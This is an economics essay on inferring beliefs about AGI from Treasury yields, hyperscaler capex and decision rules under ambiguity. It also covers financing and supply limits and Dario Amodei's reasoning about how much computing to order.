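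Yields fell for about six weeks after a release, by an average of more than 10 basis points (0.1 percentage points) at some maturities. To check whether chance could explain this, the study used 5,000 sets of random dates with the same number in each year. After allowing for the number of bonds tested, the chance of so large a movement was 3.9% for the 15-day windows and 13.2% for the 30-day ones. A different test, which kept the release dates and shifted the yields in time, gave 8.0% and 15.0%. The evidence is fairly good for the shorter window and weak for the longer one.

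Andrews and Farboodi also divided the releases by whether the median AGI date on Metaculus moved earlier (17 releases) or later (13) around them. Yields fell mainly around the 17 where it moved earlier, and the chance of so large a movement was 0.7% for the shorter window and 4.0% for the longer. Yields did not change significantly around the other 13. Dropping any one release left the pattern much the same.

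To interpret the size of the fall, they used a model in which everyone can insure against everything. Long-term real interest rates in it are roughly

real rate = impatience + γ × expected growth + yearly chance of an extreme outcome

An extreme outcome is either a disaster that kills everyone or an abundance so great that nobody needs money. Savings are useless in both cases, so when either becomes more likely, people save less and rates rise. Rates also rise with expected growth, because people who expect to be rich have less reason to save. (The full formula has a term for uncertainty about growth, which barely changed around the releases.)

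The average release lowered the relevant rate by 0.098 percentage points relative to ordinary dates. With γ = 2, this means that expected consumption growth fell by 0.049 points a year, the yearly chance of an extreme outcome fell by 0.098 points, or both fell by smaller amounts. Over 30 releases, the first two declines would total 1.47 and 2.93 points, respectively. If the extreme outcome explained the whole fall in the rate, investors must have put its chance at no less than 2.93% a year in 2022, since a probability cannot fall below zero.

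A change in the probability of an extreme outcome cannot explain all of the price movements. Ordinary Treasuries and TIPS would be equally worthless after such an outcome, so a change in its probability moves both prices in the same proportion. Yet the ratio of the two prices changed around releases at long maturities. Under the model, lower expected growth must then be at least part of the explanation, even though forecasters were predicting earlier dates for AGI at the time. Andrews and Farboodi call the implied changes surprisingly large and the model's assumptions implausible.

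### Opposite beliefs from one movement

The two tickets show how a fall in yields could mean either more or less confidence in AGI. The price of the safe bond is proportional to pw + (1 − p), so a higher belief in AGI lowers the bond's price and raises its yield if w is below 1, and does the reverse if w is above 1. Suppose the yield on the five-year bond falls from 4% to 3.9% and nothing else has changed. Investors with a weight of 1/8 who began with a belief of 51.6% must have lowered it by 0.3 percentage points. Investors with a weight of 8 who began at 1.6% must have raised theirs by 0.08 percentage points.

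Andrews and Farboodi discuss a 2026 model by Caleb Maresca in which good news about AI lowers bond yields through inequality, even though it raises expected growth for the economy as a whole. In the model, AI enriches people who own risky assets, while the people whose demand sets the price of safe bonds get poorer.

Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, question whether the bond is safe. Anyone who owns Treasury bonds is betting on growth, because the government repays its debt out of future surpluses and faster growth raises tax revenue much more than spending. By the Congressional Budget Office's rules of thumb, productivity growth that was 0.1 percentage points slower for a decade would reduce revenue by $572 billion and mandatory spending by only $43 billion.

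They calculate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of growth would raise the value of American government debt by $1.3 trillion, about 4% of its market value, even after allowing for higher real interest rates. Their post gives inconsistent figures for the resulting fall in yields, 70 basis points in one place and 101 in another. In the earlier version of Andrews and Farboodi's study, with 17 releases, the ten-year yield fell by 9 basis points over fifteen days. Using either the 70 or the 101 figure, that fall would correspond to investors expecting roughly 0.01 percentage points more growth.

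| Reading of the fall in yields | What investors concluded from an average release |
|---|---|
| Andrews and Farboodi's model, growth only | 0.049 points less consumption growth a year |
| Andrews and Farboodi's model, extreme outcomes only | 0.098 points less chance of one each year |
| Maresca's model | More growth overall, but less consumption for those who price safe bonds |
| Kung, Lustig and Paron | About 0.01 points more productivity growth a year |

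Several objections weaken the fiscal explanation. If investors had come to think American debt safer, the price of insurance against a default should have fallen, but Andrews and Farboodi found no strong pattern in that price around releases. Yields on TIPS fell as well, so lower expected inflation cannot be the full explanation. Kung, Lustig and Paron themselves warn that Congress might hand any windfall back in tax cuts, as it did with the surpluses of the late 1990s. *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US*, a Brookings working paper, adds that AI could strain the budget by displacing workers and shifting income from labour to more lightly taxed capital. These objections do not restore the pessimistic explanation, because none of them applies to Maresca's model.

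The choice of releases also affects the result. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, Björkegren (2026) examined 47 models, including 23 open ones, whose weights anyone can download. Yields fell by about 10 basis points around closed releases and rose by about 10 around open ones, so the two cancelled out when he pooled them. Forecasts of AGI moved similarly around both kinds, so a simple link from AGI beliefs to yields cannot explain the difference. He suggests that investors may expect open and closed models to benefit different people. In terms of the two tickets, the state weight might be above 1 if a few companies own the technology and below 1 if everyone can use it. He also found no meaningful difference between releases that brought the Metaculus date forward and releases that pushed it back, which casts some doubt on the split in Andrews and Farboodi's results.

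The level of yields is even harder to interpret, because the AI build-out affects it directly. In May 2026, yields on 30-year Treasuries reached their highest level since 2007. According to Reuters' *AI building boom ripples through inflation-hit Treasury market* (2026), analysts attributed this partly to AI investment, along with inflation fears and changing expectations of the Federal Reserve. Technology companies had already borrowed $250 billion that year. The Dallas Fed (2026) estimated that AI-related bonds could add long-term debt to the market in 2026 equal to as much as an eighth of what the Treasury adds. An analyst who treated the rise in yields as independent confirmation that investors expect AGI would partly be counting the same capex twice.

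## Decisions made without a single probability

The calculations so far assume that the company has a probability for AGI, even if an analyst cannot recover it. Its executives may have only a range in mind, such as a 5% to 40% chance that AGI arrives in time. The data centre in the example gains 300 with AGI and loses 40 without it, so if the probability of AGI is p, its expected gain is 340p − 40. That is a loss of 23 at 5% and a gain of 96 at 40%. The break-even probability of 11.8% lies inside the range, so the executives cannot decide whether to build by calculating an expected value.

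### Known and unknown odds

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people know the odds, from uncertainty, where they do not. Uncertainty in this sense is called Knightian uncertainty, or ambiguity.

Daniel Ellsberg showed in 1961 that the distinction affects choices. In his example, one urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. Many people prefer to bet on the known urn whether the winning color is red or black. No single probability can explain both preferences, because choosing the known urn for red implies that red has less than an even chance in the unknown urn, while choosing it for black implies that red has more. In their review of the economic literature, *Modeling Uncertainty as Ambiguity*, Ilut and Schneider (2022) defend such choices as a rational response to a lack of confidence in one's probabilities.

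### Judging each plan by its worst case

In 1989 the economists Gilboa and Schmeidler proposed a rule called maxmin expected utility. Under this rule, the company calculates the expected value of each plan at every probability in its range, then chooses the plan whose lowest expected value is highest.

Buying the data centre has a worst case of −23, while abstaining is worth 0 whatever the probability of AGI. The company therefore abstains, even though it accepts that the probability may be as high as 40%.

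Now suppose that abstaining would cost the company 400 if AGI arrived, perhaps because a rival would take its customers. The worst case for abstaining is a 40% chance of losing 400, or −160 in expectation. The worst case for buying is still −23, so the same cautious company buys. It would also buy if its probability range were 0% to 11%, since the worst cases would be −40 for buying and −44 for abstaining. Some executives have said publicly that underinvesting is the greater danger, and a company that believes this may spend heavily out of caution.

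Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that anyone whose choices satisfy a short list of conditions acts as if she followed this rule. The most distinctive condition is that someone who finds two bets equally good never objects to holding half of each, since one may do well when the other does badly. They also proved that a complete record of her choices is compatible with only one range (strictly, one set of probabilities). As with Savage's theorem, this uniqueness requires the value of money to be the same in every state.

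Savage called an early version of the worst-case rule "ultra-pessimistic". Manski's *Statistical Decision Theory for Treatment Choice* gives a medical example of why. A planner knows how often an old treatment works but not how often a new one does. Under the rule, she must keep the old treatment if she cannot rule out that the new one is worse, however well the new one performs in a trial. The criticism is weaker when evidence can narrow the range of probabilities. For example, a company following the rule would buy the data centre if seeing a new model raised its lowest estimate from 5% to 12%.

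### Staying with the status quo

Bewley's *Knightian Decision Theory* allows for people who cannot rank two plans. In it, a company leaves the status quo only if the alternative is better at every probability in its range. Buying the data centre is better at 40% but worse at 5%, so a company that had not already planned to buy one does not buy it.

But if the data centre is already in the company's plans, cancelling it is better at 5% and worse at 40%, so the company goes ahead. Two companies with the same range and the same payoffs can therefore make opposite choices because they started from different plans. Hyperscalers' construction programmes run for years, so continued building may show only that executives have not become sure enough to stop.

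Bewley's company also reacts differently from the maxmin company to the threat of losing 400. The advantage of buying over abstaining is then 740p − 40, which is −3 at p = 5% and positive above about 5.4%. Because buying is slightly worse at the bottom of the range, a Bewley company that has not planned to build still does nothing, whereas the maxmin company buys.

*Knightian decision theory. I* (2002), the published version of Bewley's paper, starts from Knight's idea that the entrepreneur's function is to take on investments with uncertain outcomes. If Knight was right, the first companies to build on a large scale may be those least troubled by ambiguity rather than those most confident about AGI.

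### Between the average and the worst case

A company may dislike ambiguity without judging everything by the worst case. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005) propose a rule for this in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*. The company first calculates its expected gain under each probability it considers possible. It then converts each expected gain into a score using a function φ, which penalises bad results more than it rewards good ones. Finally, it averages the scores, weighting each by how plausible it finds the probability behind it.

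Suppose executives think 5% and 40% are equally plausible and that φ(x) = −e^(−x/a), where a smaller a means a stronger dislike of ambiguity. The table shows the certain gain they would value exactly as much as the data centre. The last column shows what an analyst would infer from that gain if she assumed a single probability.

| a | Equivalent certain gain | Probability the analyst would infer |
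|---|---|---|
| No dislike of ambiguity | 36.5 | 22.5% |
| 100 | 19.8 | 17.6% |
| 50 | 7.2 | 13.9% |
| 25 | −5.9 | 10.0% |
| Close to 0 | −23 | 5% |

The executives' average probability is 22.5% in every row. Klibanoff and colleagues designed the model to separate the ambiguity a person perceives from her attitude to it. But an analyst who sees only one decision cannot separate the two. A company with a low average probability and little dislike of ambiguity may pay the same price as one with a high average and a strong dislike.

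### Choosing the smallest regret

Savage suggested a different rule, minimax regret. Regret is the difference between what a company gets and what it would have got from the best choice, given how things turned out. The company finds the largest possible regret for each plan and chooses the plan whose largest regret is smallest.

| Plan | Regret if AGI arrives | Regret if it does not | Largest regret |
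|---|---|---|---|
| Buy | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Abstain | 300 | 0 | 300 |

The company buys, and because the calculation uses no probability, it would do so whether it put the chance of AGI at 1% or 90%. All we can infer about its beliefs from the purchase is that it considers AGI possible and expects to gain more from a success than it would lose from a failure.

Manski applies the rule in a way that uses the range, by treating each probability, instead of each outcome, as a possible state of the world. At 5% the best choice is to abstain, so a company that buys has an expected regret of 23. At 40% the best choice is to buy, so a company that abstains has an expected regret of 96. The company still buys. Setting the two regrets equal shows that it buys if the midpoint of its range is at least 11.8%.

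The statistician Herman Chernoff objected in 1954 that regret can make a choice depend on options that nobody takes. Suppose the company could also make a bet against AI that gains 280 without AGI and loses 100 with it. The largest regret from buying the data centre rises to 320, because without AGI the company would have lost 40 when it could have gained 280. The largest regret is still 300 from abstaining, and it is 400 from the new bet. The company therefore switches from buying to abstaining, even though it does not take the new bet.

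For the original data centre, with no penalty for abstaining, each rule compares the same 11.8% with a different point in the range:

| How the company decides | When it builds the data centre |
|---|---|
| Single probability | The probability is at least 11.8% |
| Maxmin | The lowest probability is at least 11.8% |
| Bewley's rule, data centre not yet planned | The lowest probability is above 11.8% |
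| Bewley's rule, data centre already planned | The highest probability is at least 11.8% |
| Minimax regret over probabilities | The midpoint is at least 11.8% |
| Minimax regret over outcomes | Always, if AGI is possible |

An analyst who knows the payoffs exactly must therefore also know the rule before she can say what a purchase implies.

### Whether companies think in ranges

The best direct evidence comes from Germany. For *Uncertainty is More Than Risk* (2020), Bachmann, Carstensen and colleagues added a question to a long-running survey of manufacturers by the ifo economic research institute. Every quarter from 2013 to 2017, they asked 300 to 400 companies how likely their sales were to rise that quarter. Managers could give one probability, give a range or answer that they did not know.

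In 18% of the usable answers, managers were certain that sales would rise or certain that they would not. Another 59% gave a single probability and 23% gave a range, so ranges made up 28% of the answers from managers who were uncertain. Of the 422 companies that answered at least five times, 76% gave a range at least once. The average range was 17 percentage points wide.

Managers who gave ranges did not seem worse with numbers. In a 2018 follow-up survey, 82% of the companies that often gave ranges said their answers drew on regular quantitative planning, compared with 78% of those that never gave one. The midpoints of the ranges were about as accurate as the single probabilities, though neither was very accurate. Most companies alternated between the two kinds of answer, and a typical spell of giving ranges lasted 1.8 quarters. Ranges became more common during the Greek debt crisis of 2015.

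Nearly two thirds of companies said they would choose a range when they expected unusual sales, and about half said they would when their business environment had changed a lot. Both conditions describe AI well. *Uncertainty and Change*, a related study of German manufacturers by Bachmann, Carstensen and colleagues (2021), found that managers were more uncertain when growth was either unusually high or unusually low. A boom is therefore no reason to expect managers to settle on a single number.

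About 40% of companies gave caution as a reason for choosing a range. Bachmann and colleagues take this as a sign that a range can reflect what a company wants as well as what it believes, so even a direct question may not isolate its beliefs.

These managers were forecasting their own companies' sales over three months, and half of the companies had 100 employees or fewer. Forecasting AGI is much harder, which makes a hyperscaler's executives more likely to think in ranges, but they also have far more staff to study the question. The survey also shows only how managers describe their expectations. A manager who answers "5% to 40%" may then put 20% into a spreadsheet and choose the plan with the highest expected value.

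### Effects on investment

In *Essays in Macroeconomics of Microeconomic Frictions*, Kamepalli (2026) estimates how much ambiguity has affected investment by listed American companies. In his model, a company is unsure how fast its productivity will grow. It plans for a growth rate below its central estimate, and the gap is larger the more it dislikes ambiguity. It also pays a fixed cost whenever it adjusts its capital.

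He chose the strength of this dislike so that the model matched how companies' capital drifts from its ideal level between adjustments. The strength more than doubled, from 0.094 in 1995–2009 to 0.216 in 2009–2023. He then compared the model with one without ambiguity, in which selling capital costs more than buying it. Tobin's Q in the table is a company's market value relative to the cost of replacing its assets.

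| Model | Investment rate, 1995–2009 | Investment rate, 2009–2023 | Tobin's Q, 1995–2009 | Tobin's Q, 2009–2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With ambiguity | 23.7% | 21.4% | 1.97 | 2.16 |
| Without ambiguity | 23.7% | 21.3% | 1.52 | 1.50 |

The two models predict almost the same investment, so investment data alone cannot show whether ambiguity mattered. Kamepalli prefers the first because only it reproduces the rise in share valuations after 2009 while investment stayed low. But market values are an uncertain guide to ambiguity, because his result depends on managers being more cautious than the investors who value their companies. In Ling, Miao and Wang's *Robust Financial Contracting and Investment*, Tobin's Q falls when investors are the ones who dislike ambiguity.

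In Kamepalli's model, ambiguity does not always delay investment. It makes companies with too little capital invest sooner, because bad news would hurt them most, and makes companies with too much capital wait longer to shed the excess. If hyperscalers are short of capacity, as Amazon says it is, ambiguity could lead them to buy sooner.

A range of probabilities may also arise when directors each have a single probability but disagree. Garlappi, Giammarino and Lazrak (2017), in *Ambiguity and the corporation*, show in a theoretical model that such groups tend to make decisions that are inconsistent over time and invest too little as a result.

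Other evidence suggests that the level of companies' expectations matters more than their uncertainty about them. Lautenbacher (2021) studied companies' reactions to the COVID-19 crisis and found no sign that uncertainty made them wait and see, but worse expectations did predict that they would defer investment. This somewhat supports inferring expectations from capex, though a pandemic is a different kind of shock from a new technology. None of these studies covers AI spending, and Kamepalli's data end in 2023, before most of that spending.

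### A range or a pessimistic belief

An economist might object that ranges are unnecessary. The maxmin company refuses the data centre, but so would a company with a single belief of 5%. A single belief could even explain both of the maxmin company's decisions in the example. A company that gave AGI an 8% chance would refuse the original data centre, because buying it would have an expected loss of 12.8. It would buy when abstaining could cost 400, because abstaining would then have an expected loss of 32.

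Ambiguity can also look like a high required return. Kamepalli shows that his model is equivalent to one in which companies add about 5 percentage points, on average, to their discount rate. For the version of the data centre that pays 487 or 73 after five years, raising the rate from 4% to 9% raises the break-even probability from 11.8% to 19.5%. An analyst who did not know about the extra 5 points would understate the minimum probability of the higher payoff implied by a purchase.

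As with the state weight, the simpler description may predict purchases well enough. But an analyst who reports a belief of 8% misses that the executives consider 40% possible.

Offering a company bets both for and against AGI would show whether it holds a single belief or a range, because a maxmin company values each bet at the probability in its range that is worst for that bet. Suppose, ignoring interest, that one ticket pays $100 if AGI arrives and another pays $100 if it does not. A company with a single belief of 8% and a state weight of 1 would pay up to $8 for the first and $92 for the second, a total of $100. A different state weight would change the split but not the total. A maxmin company with a range of 5% to 40% would pay only $5 for the first and $60 for the second, a total of $65, although it would pay $100 for the two together. The $35 gap corresponds to the 35-point width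 of its range. A shortage of cash could not explain the gap, since a company short of cash would also offer less than $100 for the pair.

Another test is whether a company changes its choice when it is offered an option that it then declines. The company that minimises regret switched from buying to abstaining because it was offered a bet that it then declined, which a company with a single belief would not do. Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, uses such switches to define the ambiguity a person perceives. Outsiders seldom see the options a board rejected, so this test requires a company's internal papers.

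News about forecasts is easier to observe. Ilut and Schneider imagine that climate models disagree about the chance of a rise in sea level, then converge on their previous average. Someone who had been using the average has no reason to change her plans, but someone who disliked the disagreement becomes less cautious. Similarly, if AGI forecasts of 5% and 40% converged on 22.5%, a company that had been averaging them would still buy the data centre. A maxmin company that had refused to buy it would now do so, because its worst case would rise from −23 to 36.5. An analyst could therefore check whether capex rises when forecasts converge but their average stays the same. In practice, the news that brings forecasters together usually moves the average too, and their disagreement may be a poor measure of an executive's own doubt.

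## Limits on finance and supply, and the risk of bankruptcy

The analysis so far has assumed that the company can buy whatever it decides is worth buying. In practice, lenders may refuse to lend it the money, or there may not be enough chips and electricity for sale. When a limit like this keeps a company from spending as much as it wants, its spending reflects the limit. An analyst who treats that spending as the company's free choice will underestimate its confidence.

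### When a limit binds

Suppose the company in the data-centre example could build many identical data centres. A lender who insists on full repayment whether or not AGI arrives will lend at most 60 per data centre, because that is what each one returns without AGI. The company must cover the other 40 of the cost, so with 200 of its own cash it can build five.

After repaying the lender, shareholders receive 340 per data centre with AGI and nothing without it. They want to build if 340p is at least 40, which gives the same break-even probability of 11.8%. A company that thinks AGI has a 12% chance therefore builds five data centres, and so does one that thinks the chance is 90%. With another 40 of cash, each would build a sixth.

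A company's decision not to build another data centre puts an upper limit on its belief only if it could have paid for one. If it stopped because it had run out of money, its belief could be anything up to 100%.

The same thing happens in Wachter and Wachter's model, where a company buys capital until the last dollar earns exactly its user cost. With a limit on capital, the first-order condition becomes

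α × (z ÷ K)^(1−α) × Ω(p) = r + δ + λ

The new term λ is the shadow price of the limit, which is the yearly return, above the user cost, that one more dollar of capital would earn if the company could get it. λ is zero if the limit does not bind. If the limit binds, a rise in the company's belief raises λ but does not change K.

The inferred belief depends heavily on a company's shadow price, which no company reports. The table uses the earlier case, in which hopes of a tenfold boom explain the whole 2.69-fold rise in capital. The capital stock is the same in every row.

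| Shadow price (percentage points a year) | Chance of a tenfold boom next year |
|---|---|
| 0 | 26% |
| 1 | 27% |
| 10 | 39% |
| 20 | 52% |
| 40 | 79% |
| 56 | 100% |

### Cash flow as evidence of a limit

Economists have tried for decades to tell from their accounts which companies are short of finance. In *Financing Constraints and Corporate Investment* (1988), Steven Fazzari, Glenn Hubbard and Bruce Petersen studied 422 American manufacturers from 1970 to 1984. They reasoned that a company that can borrow freely should invest the same amount whether its cash flow is high or low, if its prospects are the same. They used Tobin's Q to measure prospects and estimated how much investment rose with each extra dollar of cash flow.

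They expected the largest effect among companies that paid low dividends, since a company that cannot easily raise money has a reason to keep its profits. Investment did rise most in those companies, by an estimated 46 cents per dollar in the 49 that paid the least, compared with 36 cents in a middle group of 39 and 23 cents in the other 334.

But cash flow also reflects a company's prospects. A company whose products are selling well has both more cash and more reason to expand, and its share price may not fully reflect that. In 1997 Steven Kaplan and Luigi Zingales re-examined the 49 low-dividend companies, reading their annual reports for evidence of whether the companies could have raised more money. They judged that in about 85% of the company-years, the company could have invested more than it did.

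The cash-flow effect was also largest where Kaplan and Zingales found no constraint. Each extra dollar of cash flow went with 70 cents more investment in the 19 companies that never seemed short of finance, and 34 cents more in the 22 that had probably been short at some point. In a later exchange, they pointed out that the original approach would label Microsoft as constrained in 1997, when it held almost $9 billion in cash, 18 times its yearly capital spending.

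Fazzari, Hubbard and Petersen replied that the second study had confused financing constraints with financial distress, because a company close to default may use extra cash to repay lenders instead of investing it. The dispute did not settle whether financing constraints exist, but because of it, a strong link between cash flow and investment is no longer good evidence that a company faces one.

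Owen Lamont found a cleaner test in *Cash Flow and Investment* (1997). The price of oil fell from about $27 a barrel in December 1985 to under $13 the following April, which cut oil companies' cash without making their other businesses less promising. Lamont followed about 40 divisions of 26 oil companies in non-oil industries such as chemicals. These divisions cut investment relative to other companies in the same industries, and the cuts were concentrated in divisions that the rest of the company had been subsidising.

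Lamont's experiment shows that a company's cash can affect investment unrelated to the source of that cash. It does not show that the lost investment was worth making. Managers with plenty of oil money may have been overspending on their favourite divisions, in which case the fall in cash only cut waste.

Hyperscalers' cash flow and capex have risen together, but demand for AI would raise both, so this correlation has the same weakness as the 1988 study. Legal costs are more like Lamont's oil shock. In the third quarter of 2026, Alphabet paid a $5.2 billion EU fine and Meta recorded $9.9 billion of litigation charges, as 王 reports in *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (2026). Alphabet kept its capex plan unchanged and Meta raised the bottom of its range by $5 billion. Companies short of cash would probably have cut their plans. This is weak evidence, though, because the sums are small compared with the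 capex plans and Meta may not yet have paid.

### Cash and debt in 2026

Free cash flow is a company's operating cash flow minus capex. It was negative for three of the four largest spenders in the third quarter. The table combines 王's figures with those in Rijo's *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (2026) and Amazon's reported capex.

| Company | Capex ($ billions) | Capex as a share of operating cash flow | Free cash flow ($ billions) |
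|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 78.7 | About 174% | −33.5 |
| Alphabet | 51.4 | 121% | −9.1 |
| Meta | 34.9 | 106% | −2.1 |
| Microsoft | 45.2 | At most 71% | 18.6 |

Microsoft's capex includes assets on finance leases, which it does not pay for upfront in cash, so its true share is lower. Together the four companies spent $26 billion more than their operations brought in. 王 cites a forecast from the rating agency S&P that six companies (the five hyperscalers and SpaceX) will have negative cash flow in both 2026 and 2027 and recover only by 2029. Jim Fontanelli of the research firm Arete expects the four companies in the table to spend $1.8 trillion through 2028, about $600 billion more than their businesses will generate (Saxena, 2026, *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026*).

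A company that spends more than it earns needs outside money, but it may have no trouble getting it. Alphabet sold $28.7 billion of notes and $12.4 billion of stock in the quarter, more than four times its shortfall. Its operating cash flow was also unusually low because of the fine and because it was building up an inventory of its own AI chips to sell. Alphabet's shares still fell by 12.6% after the results, their largest one-day fall ever, and managers who care about the share price may treat a reaction like that as a limit on spending.

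Much of the outside money never appears in the hyperscalers' capex. Van Nieuwerburgh cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that outsiders will supply more than half of the $2.9 trillion needed for hyperscalers' computing from 2025 to 2028. Private credit funds, which lend investors' money directly instead of through banks or public bond markets, would provide about $800 billion of that as debt. Corporate bonds would add about $200 billion and securitised loans about $150 billion.

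He describes how Meta began building Hyperion, a data centre of about two gigawatts, and then sold 80% of it to the private credit firm Blue Owl for roughly $2.5 billion. Their joint venture borrowed $27 billion at 6.58%. Meta will rent the site from 2029 on a series of four-year leases. If it leaves early and the site sells for less than a guaranteed minimum, Meta must pay the difference.

Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that Meta could have borrowed the same amount itself for at least one percentage point less, and that the difference will cost more than $5 billion over the life of the debt. He thinks Meta accepted this cost to protect its credit rating and its valuation as a software company. Outsiders can rarely observe a shadow price, but the extra point indicates one, since it is what Meta would pay to keep a dollar of debt off its balance sheet. In the earlier table, a shadow price of one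 point raises the implied chance of a tenfold boom only from 26% to 27%.

Smaller companies face much worse terms. Unsecured bonds issued by CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, yield around 15%, according to a November note by the analyst Nick Patience. That is more than eight points above Hyperion's rate. Most of the gap is probably not a shadow price, because lenders charge CoreWeave more mainly for its higher risk of default. A shadow price of eight points would raise the implied chance from 26% to 36%.

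### Shortages of chips, memory and power

For the largest companies, supply seems to limit investment more than finance does. Microsoft invested $45.2 billion in the third quarter, rather than the roughly $50 billion it had intended, because of the late deliveries that also led it to cut its plan for the year. It still had $18.6 billion of free cash flow to spare, so its spending gives only a lower bound on how strongly it believes in AI.

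The shortages start further up the supply chain. Intel said a lack of packaging, memory and other components had held back its shipments, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet's Capital Spending Outruns Cash Flow as Intel Faces Supply Limits* (2026). When supply is fixed, stronger demand mostly raises prices. Capital spending then rises with the price of memory, as Amazon's did, even if companies install no more of it.

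Electricity may be the hardest shortage to relieve. Van Nieuwerburgh calls it the binding constraint in many places, because grid connections and permits can take several years. He estimates that a 200-megawatt AI campus costs about $8.2 billion. Substations, transmission and grid connection make up $0.4 billion of that, or about 5%, but the campus can't operate without them. A company willing to pay several times the normal price for a connection may still have to wait, and therefore delay its order for chips.

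The same problem will arise with the next set of results. To meet its plan, Alphabet needs to spend between $63 billion and $73 billion in the fourth quarter, up from $51.4 billion in the third. If it spends less, late deliveries would explain the shortfall at least as well as a loss of confidence.

| Buyer | Most likely limit | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Supply | Cash to spare, and late deliveries |
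| Amazon | Supply | Too little capacity for demand, and higher spending planned for 2027 despite negative free cash flow |
| Alphabet | No clear limit on finance | Raised $41.1 billion in a quarter, though its shares fell sharply |
| Meta | Reluctance to carry debt | Accepted a higher interest rate for Hyperion |
| Smaller cloud companies | Finance | High bond yields and unfunded contracts |

Finance and supply can also limit the same project. Patience reports that a contract worth up to $44.6 billion between Anthropic and the cloud company Nscale depends on financing that nobody has yet found. If Nscale could not raise the money, Anthropic would be short of computing power.

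### Why Anthropic did not order a trillion dollars of computing

An AI laboratory has no older business to cover the losses from a large mistake. In February 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, why the company was not buying far more computing power if it expected a "country of geniuses in a data center" so soon. The transcript, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, explains in unusual detail how a laboratory's chief executive uses his beliefs about AI to decide how much computing power to order.

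Amodei was about 90% sure that such a system would exist within ten years, and he had a hunch, at roughly even odds, that it would take only one to three. He was less sure how soon customers would pay for it. Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year and had reached an annual rate of around $10 billion. A data centre takes a year or two to build or reserve, so he had to decide in early 2026 how much computing capacity to have at the end of 2027.

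| Growth | Yearly revenue, start of 2026 | End of 2026 | End of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold a year | $10 billion | $100 billion | $1 trillion |
| Fivefold a year | $10 billion | $50 billion | $250 billion |
| Tenfold, but a year late | $10 billion | $10 billion | $100 billion |

If he trusted the first row, he could order $1 trillion of computing a year. He said this would mean $5 trillion in total, because the commitment would last about five years. If revenue then came to $800 billion, he said, "there's no hedge on earth that could stop me from going bankrupt". If revenue grew fivefold, Anthropic would owe four times its revenue. He chose instead to buy enough for fairly strong growth and to accept that Anthropic might have to turn customers away.

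The delay between the technology and the revenue matters most in his argument. He thought trillions of dollars of revenue might arrive one or two years after the country of geniuses. He could stretch that estimate to five years, though he was sceptical it would take that long. New drugs, for example, would still need trials, factories and regulators' approval. A laboratory could therefore be right about AGI and still go bankrupt before the money arrived. He also gave a simpler reason why Anthropic had not ordered $10 trillion of computing for mid-2027, which was that "it can't be produced".

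Patel was not persuaded and argued that a real country of geniuses would not have to wait for customers, because it could start its own companies or work on better AI. He put human wages at about $50 trillion a year and thought that even Amodei's slowest timeline called for $10 trillion of computing by 2029. Anthropic's orders made sense to him, but they seemed to fit a belief that trillions of dollars of value were ten years away.

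Amodei replied that he found it hard to see revenue staying below trillions of dollars until 2030. He said the industry was building 10 to 15 gigawatts that year and roughly tripling that amount annually, which would bring it to about 300 gigawatts in 2029. At $10 billion to $15 billion a year per gigawatt, that would cost $3 trillion to $4.5 trillion a year. So the industry as a whole was buying what Patel's argument required, even if no single laboratory was.

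That answers Patel for the industry but not for Anthropic. Patel had guessed that Anthropic might have 10 gigawatts by 2027 or 2028, and Amodei told him that Patel's numbers were too small but gave no others. In October, *Anthropic's Mega Data Center Sprint* (Parekh, 2026) gave the company's path as 1.4 gigawatts in 2025, 5 in 2026, 9.5 in 2027 and over 15 in 2028. Patel's guess was close to the 2027 figure. After 2026, the path less than doubles each year, which is slower than the tripling Amodei described for the industry.

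Amodei's explanation is still coherent, and it shows that his order depends on how much revenue he expects by a certain date and on what happens if he is wrong. His belief about AGI affects the order only through those two things.

### The newsvendor rule

Operations researchers have a standard formula for this decision. A newspaper seller must choose how many copies to buy before she knows how many people will want one. She loses the profit on each missed sale if she buys too few, and what she paid for each unsold copy if she buys too many. Francis Edgeworth solved a similar problem in 1888, when he asked how much cash a bank should keep for withdrawals.

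Another copy is worth buying as long as its expected profit is at least its expected loss:

chance that it sells × profit if it sells ≥ chance that it does not × loss if it does not

She therefore stops at the quantity q for which

probability that demand is no more than q = profit ÷ (profit + loss)

If the profit and the loss are equal, the right-hand side is one half, and she orders the median (50th percentile) of expected demand. If the loss is four times the profit, the right-hand side is one fifth, and she orders the 20th percentile.

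Suppose a laboratory gives tenfold growth a 70% chance and fivefold growth a 30% chance. Under Amodei's simplification that it needs as much computing each year as it has revenue, it has a 70% chance of needing $1 trillion of computing and a 30% chance of needing $250 billion. With the same forecast, it would order $1 trillion of computing if it bought for the 50th percentile and $250 billion if it bought for the 20th.

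An analyst who sees the smaller order can work backwards to the most optimistic forecast that would fit it:

| Loss on an unused dollar of computing, relative to the profit on a used one | Percentile ordered | Highest chance of tenfold growth that fits an order for $250 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50th | 50% |
| 4 | 20th | 80% |
| 9 | 10th | 90% |
| 19 | 5th | 95% |

Bankruptcy makes the loss larger, and it does so all at once. Suppose a used dollar of computing earns a dollar of profit and an unused one loses a dollar. Ordering $1 trillion instead of $250 billion gains $750 billion if growth is tenfold and loses $750 billion if it is fivefold. With a 70% chance of tenfold growth, the larger order has an expected advantage of

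0.7 × 750 − 0.3 × 750 = $300 billion

But if the laboratory would go bankrupt in the slower case, it would also lose everything it might have earned later, which has some value V. The larger order is then worth making only if 0.3 × V is at most $300 billion, so V must be at most $1 trillion.

A laboratory that expects AGI a few years later has a great deal to gain by surviving until then. V may therefore be highest for the laboratories most confident about AGI, and such a laboratory might order less than one that expects only steady growth. Logically, this largely answers Patel's objection, though it does not show that Amodei's forecast is right. Shareholders' limited liability gives a laboratory a reason to order more, because lenders and suppliers would bear part of the loss.

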